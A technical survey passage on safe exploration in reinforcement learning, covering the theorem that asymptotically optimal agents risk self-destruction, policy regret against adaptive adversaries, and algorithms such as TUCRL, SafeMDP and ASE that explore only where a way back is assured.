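Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" unrelated to real incapacitation. Conversely, an agent that had set up a copy of itself on another machine might go on operating after the original stopped receiving observations, and on some views of personal identity it would not have been destroyed. For readers who doubt that destruction can be formally defined, they suggest using a human judge. The event occurs if a particular person, shown the history and asked whether the agent seemed to have been destroyed, would answer yes with probability above 0.9.

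Strictly speaking, the theorem rules out an agent that always has some recognisable way of destroying itself, with a chance of success that never dwindles, but never uses it. People who walk beside busy roads every day live this way. To avoid destruction, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to lose every such opportunity, and an agent that can still act on the world in powerful ways can usually also destroy itself. "Incapacitated" is therefore a fair guess at what the second outcome would look like in practice, but the proof doesn't establish it.

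### What changes for weakly optimal agents

Weak optimality constrains only the average gap, so the paper's second theorem replaces "infinitely often" with "regularly". A situation occurs regularly if the fraction of steps on which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. The theorem says that, again with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A weakly optimal robot that passed the cliff only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could stay clear of the edge every time, but a strongly optimal one could not. The second theorem would apply to a weakly optimal robot that passed the cliff on every hundredth step.

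The conclusion of the published proof of this version appears too strong for plans of more than one step. The proof shows that a weakly optimal agent cannot regularly be one step short of a possible heaven, but then assumes that this can happen only finitely often. Suppose that γ = 1/2, that the safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and that the button works only after three presses in a row, the first two of which give no reward. Before the first press, even a heaven behind the third press is worth only γ² = 1/4, which is less than the reward for the safe action. The agent could press twice on rare occasions, always refuse the third press, and still be weakly optimal, because the moments after a second press would make up a vanishing fraction of its time steps.

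The argument holds if the agent is patient enough. For a plan of m steps, γ^(m−1) must exceed the agent's long-run value. With γ = 0.99 and a wage of 1/2, this is true for plans of up to 69 steps, so the agent must still take many short routes to disaster. Even where this condition fails, agents such as BayesExp are not protected if Cohen, Catt and Hutter are right that they try everything anyway.

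### The gridworld experiment

The proofs don't establish how soon disaster occurs, so Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran the three agents in a small simulated world. The world is a 10×10 grid with walls and reward dispensers, adapted from the one Cohen and colleagues used to test Inq in 2019. A dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and is at least five moves from the start. For the new experiment, they added traps, which give a reward of −30 on every step forever. Each cell has a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, the same as for a dispenser.

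The agents initially believed that any given cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Under those beliefs, stepping into an unknown cell carried a substantial chance of receiving −30 per step forever, against a possible reward of at most 1 per step. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling still explored until they fell into traps.

A fourth agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from deferring, and otherwise maximises expected reward. The mentor in this experiment used the traps' locations to avoid them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three asymptotically optimal agents and more than the mentor, whose movements were not directed towards staying near a dispenser. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of its steps.

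These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The environment was a toy grid of a hundred cells, and the agents could only approximate ideal planning. They looked six steps ahead, although their effective horizon was about 100 steps, and estimated the value of each plan from 1,200 random samples. The published averages come from a single random seed, though other seeds gave similar results.

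The comparison also favours Mentee, because its mentor had been told what the other agents had to find out by stepping on it. The experiment also did not include an agent that simply maximised expected reward without a mentor. Given the beliefs above, such an agent would presumably have stayed put and earned roughly nothing, which is still far better than −30 per step. The results clearly show how much reward agents lose through compulsory exploration in a grid full of traps, but they show less clearly how much of Mentee's advantage came from its mentor and how much from declining to explore.

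### Exploring only where a trusted model rules out permanent harm

Cohen presented the paper in a forum thread, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and summed up his view as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He thought a person or some other trusted party should explore instead. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper there for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that an agent that must never cause a disaster needs a mentor that already meets that standard. But he thought some exploration could still be safe, because an agent that has learned a good model of the world can look for situations where it is unsure what will happen but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is fairly sure they won't poison him.

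Shah's proposal doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent that follows it is not asymptotically optimal. If an action might cause permanent harm under the agent's model, the agent never takes it and forgoes any heaven it may lead to. The construction in the Try Everything proof also works with the rewards reversed. For any harmless habit, such as trying new foods, there is a computable environment identical to the true one until the agent does it for, say, the eighth time, after which every reward is 0. Past experience can never exclude every such environment, so the agent's confidence in its model has to come partly from assumptions about how the world works. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise write that methods that seek opportunities while avoiding dangers need additional modelling assumptions to tell the two apart in an unknown environment.

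Under suitable assumptions, Shah's kind of exploration has provable guarantees. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that moves only through states certified as safe by its confidence bounds, and adds states to the certified set as it learns. With probability at least 1−δ, it never enters a state whose safety score is below the required threshold. It stops exploring after a finite number of steps and then follows a policy close to the best one restricted to the safe space, so missing higher rewards outside that space doesn't count against it.

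Another participant in the thread asked whether the result matters in real life, since he knows that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and does not need to prepare for worlds where they do. Cohen replied that a best policy for the true environment certainly exists and that one could follow it, but that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics. Under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, he argued, one either gives up some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies with it, or risks destruction. This seems right but incomplete. The theorem depends on treating every computable possibility as worth trying eventually, a standard few people would accept for themselves. But considering fewer possibilities only helps if the truth is still among them, and someone has to decide which ones to leave out.

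A third participant suggested using Bayesian optimality instead, since a Bayesian agent may stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking. Cohen agreed that such an agent handles the trade-off better, but said that how much it explores depends entirely on its prior. If "parents" can steer it towards situations where learning is less dangerous, he saw no reason not to use them. The paper ends with the same comparison to parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until its beliefs are accurate enough for it to recognise the dangers it must never investigate.

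The thread also discussed weaker but still useful guarantees. One participant suggested comparing the agent with the best of a limited set of strategies that excludes lucky guesses, but he acknowledged that an obvious set, such as all programs that run in polynomial time, includes one that happens to pick the right lever without any evidence. The only alternative Cohen could offer was the guarantee that Mentee will eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

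## Policy regret: charging the agent for how its actions changed the world

Asymptotic optimality does not penalise damage the agent has already done, because the comparator starts from the agent's own history. The standard definition of regret in online learning has the same feature. Online learning studies repeated choices against an adversary, which represents the environment and may make outcomes as unfavourable as possible. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that the standard definition loses much of its meaning once the adversary reacts to the agent's actions. They proposed policy regret as a replacement and found only two earlier papers on the problem.

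### Swapping one action or the whole sequence

Online learning counts losses instead of rewards, so a loss of 0 corresponds to a reward of 1 and a loss of 1 to a reward of 0. Before the game starts, the adversary fixes a loss function f_t for each step, which may depend on all the agent's actions up to and including step t. The agent chooses actions X_1, X_2 and so on, possibly at random, and sees only the losses it incurs. In the simplest case, the comparator takes one fixed action y at every step. The two definitions are then

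$$\text{Standard regret}=\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

$$\text{Policy regret}=\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\Big]$$

To compute the comparator's loss at step t, standard regret replaces the agent's action at t but keeps its real actions before t. Policy regret replaces the whole sequence of actions, so the adversary's reactions change too. The two are equal if losses depend only on the current action. Otherwise, as Arora et al. point out, the comparator in standard regret describes something that could never happen, because the adversary would have to react to the agent's real actions while the agent took different ones.

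Suppose the adversary assigns a loss of 1 at every step if the agent's first action was b, and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts with b loses 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Replacing its first action with a would reduce that step's loss by 1, but replacing any later action would make no difference, because the history would still begin with b. Its standard regret is therefore 1. If the agent had played a throughout, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is 1,000.

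This is the two-lever example with losses in place of rewards. Policy regret gives the same answer as ordinary regret in reinforcement learning, where the comparator also starts afresh from the initial state. Standard regret gives the same answer as γ-regret. The button leads to a similar split over 1,000 steps:

| What the agent does | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the wrong lever | 1 | 1,000 |
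| Presses the button at once in the bad world | 1/2 | 500 |
| Never presses the button in the good world | 500 | 500 |

The last row assumes that the button gives a reward of 1 on the step when the agent presses it. If the higher reward started one step later, standard regret for never pressing would drop to 0, because swapping a single action would never reach that reward. Standard regret can therefore fail to count a missed opportunity as well as a disaster. Policy regret would hardly change and, like ordinary regret, gives no extra credit for caution.

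An agent can even lower its standard regret by making its comparators worse off. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, suppose an action always leads to a loss of 1 on the next step, whatever the agent then does. An agent that keeps repeating this action loses 1 per step, but so does every comparator, so standard regret stops growing.

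### An adversary that never forgets

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with a version of the two-lever argument, in which the first step has zero loss and the first action determines the loss on every later step. The agent's standard regret in their example is zero, because changing the action on any one step doesn't change the loss on that step.

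Policy regret can grow linearly even without a trap. EXP3, a widely used bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it in response to the losses. An adversary can repeat EXP3's calculations and set the loss of each action equal to its current probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing all k actions equally often and loses about 1/k per step. If it had stuck to one action, the probability the adversary computed for that action would have fallen, and so would the loss. The agent could improve its position at any time, but the adversary remembers the agent's whole past and uses it to set losses that steer the agent away from doing so.

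### Repeating each action until the past wears off

The positive result applies to adversaries with limited memory. An adversary is m-memory-bounded if the loss at each step depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A fee for changing actions is an example with m = 1, since the fee depends only on whether the current action differs from the previous one.

Arora and colleagues take an existing bandit algorithm and slow it down, a technique called mini-batching. The algorithm chooses an action, the agent repeats it for τ steps, and the algorithm then receives the average loss over those steps as if it were the loss from a single step. After the first m steps of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action. From then on, the agent's losses are the same as if it had always played that action, which is the comparison that policy regret requires. If the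 original algorithm has standard regret of at most R(J) over J steps and τ is larger than m, the slowed-down version satisfies

$$\text{Policy regret}\ \le\ \tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau$$

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ decisions, each lasting τ steps. The second allows for up to m distorted losses at the start of each batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the distortion but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) grows like √J, as it does for EXP3, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3).

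With two actions, a million steps and m = 1, the published formulas give batches of about 47 steps and a regret bound of about 43,000, or 0.043 per step. The bound grows in proportion to m+1. If the effects of an action last for 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative until T reaches about ten billion, because before then it exceeds the largest loss the agent could suffer. A designer who knows m can choose longer batches, which makes the same inequality informative before 100,000 steps.

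Bounded memory rules out permanent traps by definition. If an agent chooses b once and a ever after, then after m more steps its losses are the same as if it had never chosen b. A wrong lever pull can therefore affect losses on at most m+1 steps. The two-lever adversary's losses depend on the first action throughout the game, so its m is T−1, and a batch longer than m would fill the whole game. The assumption also excludes permanent benefits, such as a button that improves the world forever after one press.

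### The cost of changing actions

Arora and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could achieve policy regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that none can, up to logarithmic factors. Their adversary fixes each action's losses in advance and adds 1 whenever the agent switches actions, so it needs to remember only the agent's previous action.

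All the actions' losses rise and fall together in a random pattern, and one action is always slightly better than the others. The agent sees only one loss per step, so it cannot tell whether a low loss means a good action or a low point in the pattern. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition for an earlier version of the result, which is that the agent learns which action is better only by switching between them. Over a million steps, with a gap of about 0.01, it needs on the order of 10,000 switches, each of which adds 1 to its loss. If it switches far less often, it can't identify the better action and loses about 0.01 per step, which also adds up to about 10,000.

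The hard part of the proof is choosing the random pattern. If it were independent from step to step, the agent could average it away while sticking to one action. An ordinary random walk would hide the gap but wander outside the allowed range of losses. Dekel and colleagues avoid both problems with a walk that jumps back 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) proves a sharper lower bound, of order k^(1/3)(T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number k of actions.

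An agent that could see the losses of all actions at every step would have regret of order √T even with switching costs, or about 1,000 in this example instead of 10,000. Limited memory therefore removes permanent disasters, but an agent that sees only the losses of the actions it takes still learns more slowly if each change of action adds to its loss.

### Environments that allow quick recovery

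The two earlier papers also relied on the effects of mistakes fading over time. In 2002, Merhav and co-authors proved a T^(2/3) bound on policy regret for memory-bounded adversaries and an agent that sees every action's loss. According to Arora and colleagues, Merhav's group did not explain what was wrong with the standard definition. In 2006, de Farias and Megiddo studied "reactive environments", in which the agent's choices influence later outcomes. They assumed that, from any point in the game, an agent can estimate the true value of any fixed action by repeating it for long enough. This assumption fails after a wrong lever pull, because the good action then always yields 0.

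Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, allow the recovery time to grow with the length of the mistake. They compare two people in the same environment, one who acts perfectly from the start and one who makes k possibly bad choices and then learns the truth. The environment is "value-stable" if the second person can catch up with the first except for a loss d(k), where d(k)/k goes to zero. A loss of √k is therefore acceptable, but a loss of k/10 is not. The full definition also allows a small error per step and limits how often chance can make the loss larger.

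A ladder of slot machines illustrates the condition. Suppose only the machine on the bottom rung pays, and the agent can descend only one rung at a time. After climbing k rungs, the agent needs k steps to get back, so the ladder is not value-stable, even though the agent can always recover. The ladder becomes value-stable if a single action takes the agent straight to the bottom.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some agent reaches the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. They also show why the loss caused by the first k actions must grow more slowly than k. In one environment, action a always gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. In the alternatives, b gives 2 once the agent has chosen it more times in a row than it has chosen a in total. An agent that has chosen a 1,000 times must therefore choose b more than 1,000 times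 in a row to test for the higher reward. To find that reward in every alternative, the agent must repeat such tests forever, so in the first environment its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below.

Ryabko and Hutter propose a weaker target for environments with irreversible actions. For each possible history, they take the best average reward the agent can still attain, and they require the agent to earn at least the lowest of these values. With the levers, the lowest value is 0 in both worlds, so every agent meets the target. With the button, it is 0 in the bad world but 1 in the good world, because an agent that has not yet pressed the button still can. The agent must therefore press it eventually, as asymptotic optimality also requires, but any disaster that follows no longer counts as a failure.

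### Opponents who remember

In games, an action has lasting effects through the other players' responses. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two players who always defect earn 0.2 each per round. Two who play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat has linear standard regret, because standard regret compares it with defecting every round against an opponent who never retaliates. Its policy regret, as Liu and colleagues define it, is sublinear. The example shows that low policy regret need not imply low standard regret, a question posed in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

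*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to games with states. The agent plays T episodes against an opponent who responds to its policies. Each episode starts from the same state, so no state can trap the agent for longer than an episode, but an opponent who remembers the first episode can still impose linear regret. Regret can also be large when the opponent's memory is short. If the opponent may respond arbitrarily to each policy, the agent learns nothing about one policy from trying another, and the lower bound on regret grows with the number of deterministic policies. With four states, five steps per episode and two actions, there are 2^20 of these, or about a million.

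Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to be consistent, meaning that it responds the same way at a given state and step whenever the agent's recent policies agree there. They prove regret of order √T against consistent opponents with limited memory and a fixed response rule. This does not contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, whose proof needs losses that drift over time. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same rate when the agent sees the state only partially, and shows that no algorithm can improve on it.

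The same paper replaces the sharp memory limit with gradual forgetting. The weight of each past policy in the opponent's memory is multiplied by λ every episode, and after each change of policy the agent waits about log(2T)/(1−λ) episodes before it relies on the results. In a game of T = 1 million episodes, the wait is about 1,450 episodes for λ = 0.99 and 14,500 for λ = 0.999, but for λ = 0.99999 it is about 1.45 million, which is longer than the game.

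Liu and colleagues show that limiting an opponent's memory to recent rounds is not always enough, because its own moves can carry information forward. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round has a memory of one round. But after a single defection by either player it defects forever, because each of its defections triggers the next. This cannot happen in the 2012 setting, where losses depend only on the agent's own recent actions. To exclude it, they require the influence of earlier rounds on the opponent's choice probabilities to fade exponentially. Their condition also means that no move can be certain after one history and impossible after another, so an opponent that might ever cooperate always has some chance of doing so again.

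*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the adversary's reaction to the order of √T. Over a million steps, that allows a permanent loss of about 0.001 per step. A wrong lever pull causes a loss of 1 per step, a thousand times the limit. Policy regret counts that whole loss against the agent, but the regret can be kept sublinear only where the harm wears off or is too small to be a disaster.

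## Regret against the best policy within the reachable or safely reachable states

Under policy regret, the comparator starts from the beginning and may go anywhere, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent forever. Regret guarantees are easier to prove if the comparator must stay within a restricted set of states. These might be the states from which the agent can always return to its start, the states where the agent ends up, or the states the agent can establish as safe before entering them. These restrictions are easy to confuse because in a world without traps each may leave the comparator free to go everywhere, but the regret of an agent that enters a trap differs greatly between them.

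### Worlds where the agent can always get back

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, write that regret guarantees are impossible for MDPs in general "unless we modify our criterion", since the agent may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They kept the criterion and considered only weakly communicating MDPs. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy, like the steps of a machine's start-up routine.

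In both kinds of MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats this condition as necessary for vanishing regret, for the reason shown by the example of the two levers. Because these averages are equal, a weakly communicating MDP also contains no traps in Kosoy's sense.

The diameter of a weakly communicating MDP can still be infinite, because no policy leads back to the start-up states. Bartlett and Tewari therefore replace the diameter with the span H, the largest difference in total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. Their regret bound is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, but the agent must know an upper limit on H in advance. They also proposed a version that doesn't need this limit. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in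 Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof.

### Giving up on states that cannot be reached

Fruit and colleagues wanted an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge because the people who set up a learning problem often list states that can never occur. In the video game Breakout, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but no sequence of shots produces it from a full wall. In a standard taxi simulation, the states are all combinations of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations are unreachable.

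Unreachable states mislead optimistic algorithms. UCRL, the best-known one for this setting, keeps a range of plausible values for every transition probability and plans using the most favourable values. It assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward, and that each action is as likely to lead there as the data allow. If no action leads there, UCRL keeps searching for one, and its regret grows linearly.

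An agent that plans only over states it has already visited might never discover the rest of the reachable world, and its regret could again be linear. TUCRL, an algorithm by Fruit and colleagues (the T stands for "truncated"), instead rules out transitions temporarily. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching any new state, TUCRL sets the probability of reaching a new state that way to zero. With 50 states and two actions, the cut-off is 10 tries at step 10,000 and 100 tries at step one million. So if the agent has tried an action 50 times, TUCRL rules out reaching a new state that way at step 10,000 but allows it again from step 250,000. Over a million steps, the agent spends at most about 20,000 on actions it has tried too few times for TUCRL to rule out new states.

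With high probability, TUCRL's regret is at most of order

$$D^{C}\sqrt{\Gamma^{C}S^{C}AT}+(D^{C})^{2}S^{3}A$$

up to logarithmic factors. The superscript C restricts a quantity to the communicating states, so D^C is their diameter and S^C their number, while Γ^C is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The second term covers an early period in which regret may grow linearly. With 50 states, two actions and a diameter of 10, it is 25 million even before constants and logarithms, so the guarantee is uninformative for at least that long.

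In simulations of the taxi problem, averaged over 20 runs, UCRL's regret grew linearly when the state list included the 100 impossible states, while TUCRL learned normally. Without those states, the two performed about equally well. Both algorithms used confidence intervals a hundredth as wide as the theory prescribes, so the test supports the idea of truncation more than it supports the theorem.

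### Why the regret cannot be logarithmic

In a communicating MDP, UCRL's regret eventually grows only like log T. Fruit and colleagues prove that an agent facing possibly unreachable states cannot achieve logarithmic regret without a very long delay. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Another gives no reward but has probability ε of taking the agent to a state where it can receive a reward of 1 per step. The agent does not know ε, which may be zero.

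If ε is zero, every try of the second action loses 1/2, so an agent whose regret is at most ln T can make no more than 2 ln T tries. If ε is 0.01, the agent needs about 100 tries to reach the better state. The limit of 2 ln T allows 100 tries only when T is about 5 × 10²¹, and until then the agent loses about 1/2 per step. In general, an agent with logarithmic regret in the world where ε is zero must have linear regret in some worlds where ε is positive, for a time exponential in their diameter. TUCRL's cut-off allows 100 tries within about 40,000 steps, but its regret grows like √T when the better state is unreachable. Fruit and colleagues think this is the better trade-off.

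The example resembles the wage and the button, except that the agent can press this button as often as it likes and is no worse off afterwards. Later work on average-reward regret also assumes that the agent can try actions without lasting harm. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) covers weakly communicating MDPs whose span is below a given limit. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm with regret K(M) log T, plus smaller terms, in every communicating MDP M. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had shown that K(M) is the best possible constant. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which concerns infinite diameters. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that if the agent could mistake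 another model for the true one, any algorithm with sublinear regret keeps returning to suboptimal actions forever. These returns do no lasting harm when every state is recoverable.

TUCRL's guarantee also requires the agent to start among the communicating states. If the world has several separate regions, the agent must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Neither the two-lever nor the wage-and-button example meets this requirement. A world that does meet it may contain disastrous states, but the agent cannot reach them, and TUCRL's achievement is to stop wasting time trying. The criterion therefore doesn't measure how well an agent avoids disaster. Fruit and colleagues left open what happens when the agent starts in a state to which it can never return.

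### Where the agent finally settles

An agent that makes irreversible transitions eventually moves only among a fixed set of states. Its comparator could be the best policy that never leaves that set, but the resulting regret ignores any loss from entering a trap. After a wrong lever pull, the set contains only the state with reward 0, so the best policy within it also gets 0 and the agent has no regret. The same is true of an agent that presses the button in the bad world.

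Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret against this comparator also leaves missed opportunities unpenalized. An agent that never presses the button stays in the state where it earns 1/2 per step, and no policy confined to that state earns more. An agent can even have negative regret by ruining itself late. If it works for n steps and then presses the button in the bad world, it has earned n/2 while its comparator has earned nothing. As with the algorithm that made its competitors look bad, low regret here may only mean that the agent has reduced what the comparator can earn.

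The idea seems to come up mainly as a side effect of other definitions. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, discuss it in connection with Kakade's sample complexity of exploration, which also starts from the agent's own history. They describe an agent that enters a "safe island", a region where it can act safely but from which it knows no safe way back. On a "True Safe Island", no safe way back exists. An agent that may be stuck there forever can still count as optimal, because the best safe policy from that point would also have to stay.

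On a "False Safe Island", a safe way back exists, but the agent can't establish that it is safe. If the best policy would leave and earn more elsewhere, the agent accrues regret at every step it stays, possibly forever. By this measure, an agent does better on an island whose bridge has collapsed than on one with a sound bridge that it won't risk crossing.

### Keeping a way home

Other researchers require the agent to stay out of such places to begin with. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, imagine that somebody may recall the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

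$$\Pr\big(\pi_r\text{ leads from }S_T\text{ back to the home state}\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the world. A higher δ here means more safety, whereas in most other guarantees δ is the permitted probability of failure. The agent then chooses the δ-safe policy that explores most effectively.

A single return policy has to work across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is to the left in half of them and up in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. Every one of these worlds has a safe route home, but the agent doesn't know which route is safe, so it should not set out. An agent that plans with average transition probabilities can miss this danger. The agent must also be able to learn about a place before going there, so its beliefs about different places have to be correlated.

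Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition by a stricter one that a planner can check efficiently, by subtracting a penalty for uncertain transitions. They tested the method on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where a simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain had fallen:

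| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious rovers, each increase in permitted risk led to more knowledge, and at δ = 1 safe exploration was impossible. The result comes from one simulated terrain, but it shows that a safety requirement can improve exploration when the alternative is an early accident.

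The rover replans after every step, so its safety level applies to each plan and not to its whole lifetime. If it took the full risk allowed by a 2% limit on 35 separate occasions, its chance of surviving them all would be just under one half. Roderick and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that is only very likely to be safe at each step will do something dangerous if it runs for long enough.

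### Expanding a safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require safety over the whole run. Every state has an unknown safety score, which must not fall below a threshold, and the agent can take noisy measurements of the score where it stands. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a set of states known to be safe, which may be a single state with an action that leads back to it. It adds a new state only if the state passes three tests:

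- its score must be above the threshold, judging from measurements nearby;
- the agent must be able to get there from the current safe set;
- the agent must be able to return from there through safe states.

The first test assumes that nearby states have similar scores. If the score changes by at most 1 per metre, and the agent is confident that the score where it stands is 3 above the threshold, then everything within 3 metres is safe. Of the places where a high score could extend the safe set, the agent visits and measures the one it is least certain about, then repeats the tests. SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows in advance exactly where each action leads.

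With probability at least 1−δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found essentially everything it could safely reach. This reachable region depends on the designer's assumptions as well as the terrain. If the designer assumes that the score can change twice as fast, each measurement counts over only half the distance. The agent may then stop at a smaller region and still satisfy the theorem.

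In a test on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. When the rover avoided steep climbs but ignored the need to return, it soon ran out of safe moves. When it considered only whether it could get back and treated the map as flat, it tried an unsafe slope. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence ranges than their theorem requires, so the theorem does not guarantee SafeMDP's result.

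SafeMDP explores without trying to earn reward, unlike its successor in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. The newer algorithm also replaces SafeMDP's statistical model with a local average. The model's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the average takes constant time to update. The newer algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method of the same kind, with no violations. A decade after SafeMDP, it still needs a safe starting set, known transitions and a known limit on how fast the scores change.

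### The safe-PAC-MDP criterion

Roderick and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows the transitions (where its actions lead). The agent does know the reward for every action in every state, and a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. But an action that looks harmless may leave the agent with only dangerous choices, as when a tightrope walker loses balance a moment before falling.

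Let Z_safe be the set of state-action pairs from which some policy returns to the initial safe set with probability 1 and never incurs a negative reward. The comparator is the best policy that stays within Z_safe. An algorithm is safe-PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, both of the following hold:

- the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs;
- the number of steps on which its value is more than ε below the comparator's is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, 1/δ and the other relevant quantities.

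(The inequality in the published definition points the other way, evidently by mistake, since it would limit the number of good steps.)

The similarity assumption takes the form of analogies. A walker can practise on a rope a metre above the ground, because the same movement has the same effect on a high one. The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), works as follows:

1. It plans the most rewarding route that its data do not rule out.
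2. If it has already certified every state-action pair the route might involve, it follows the route.
3. Otherwise, it finds the points where the route leaves the certified set and practises similar actions inside the set.
4. When practice has shown where the new actions and the way back can lead, it certifies them. If nothing useful remains to practise, it marks the new actions as unsafe and plans again.

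Certification also requires a known positive lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome. Without one, no finite amount of practice could rule out a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall. Every safe extension of the certified set must also have a return path whose actions resemble those already in the set. This is a strong assumption, but without it the agent could perform far worse than the comparator forever.

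ASE satisfies the criterion, but the proven upper bound on its learning time is very large. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula allows at least on the order of 10¹⁰ samples per state for every state-action pair. Roderick and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight and used experiments to show that ASE is efficient. In a grid world with five islands surrounded by dangerous states, the standard algorithms MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy entered an average of 85, 5,016 and 915 unsafe states, respectively. ASE and the other safe algorithms entered none, and ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe algorithms.

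### What the safe comparator does with the button

In the wage-and-button example, the initial safe set contains the wage. Pressing the button is irreversible in both worlds, so it never belongs to the returnable set, even when it leads to a reward of 1 forever. The comparator can therefore only work for the wage, which earns it 1/2 per step.

| What the agent does | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world | Keeps a way back? |
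|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at once | −T/2 | T/2 | No |
| Works for n steps, then presses | −(T−n)/2 | (T−n)/2 | No |
| Never presses | 0 | 0 | Yes |

An agent that never presses has zero regret in both worlds, whether the probability of the good world is one in a million or 99%. In the good world it gives up T/2 in reward, but the criterion does not count that loss as regret.

The ban on irreversible steps keeps the agent from pressing, which the comparator alone would not do. At p = 0.9, pressing at once has an expected regret of −0.4T, much better than zero, so an agent judged only on regret would press. Roderick and colleagues could have let the comparator enter True Safe Islands, such as the good world's reward. They decided against it because the agent would then have to examine every possible way back from every island to tell the two kinds of island apart.

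These methods depend on a safe starting set. In the two-lever example, the agent initially knows of no safe action, so none of them can begin. Supplying a safe set would mean telling the agent which lever is good, leaving it nothing to learn.

### Safe behaviour that small steps cannot reach

Recent work has relaxed some assumptions about the environment's dynamics. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return test to random transitions. From each new state, the agent must be able to return to the safe set without ever leaving the states it has judged safe, whatever random transitions occur. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) guarantees that the learner selects only trajectories whose probabilities of staying safe and of returning to the start exceed chosen levels.

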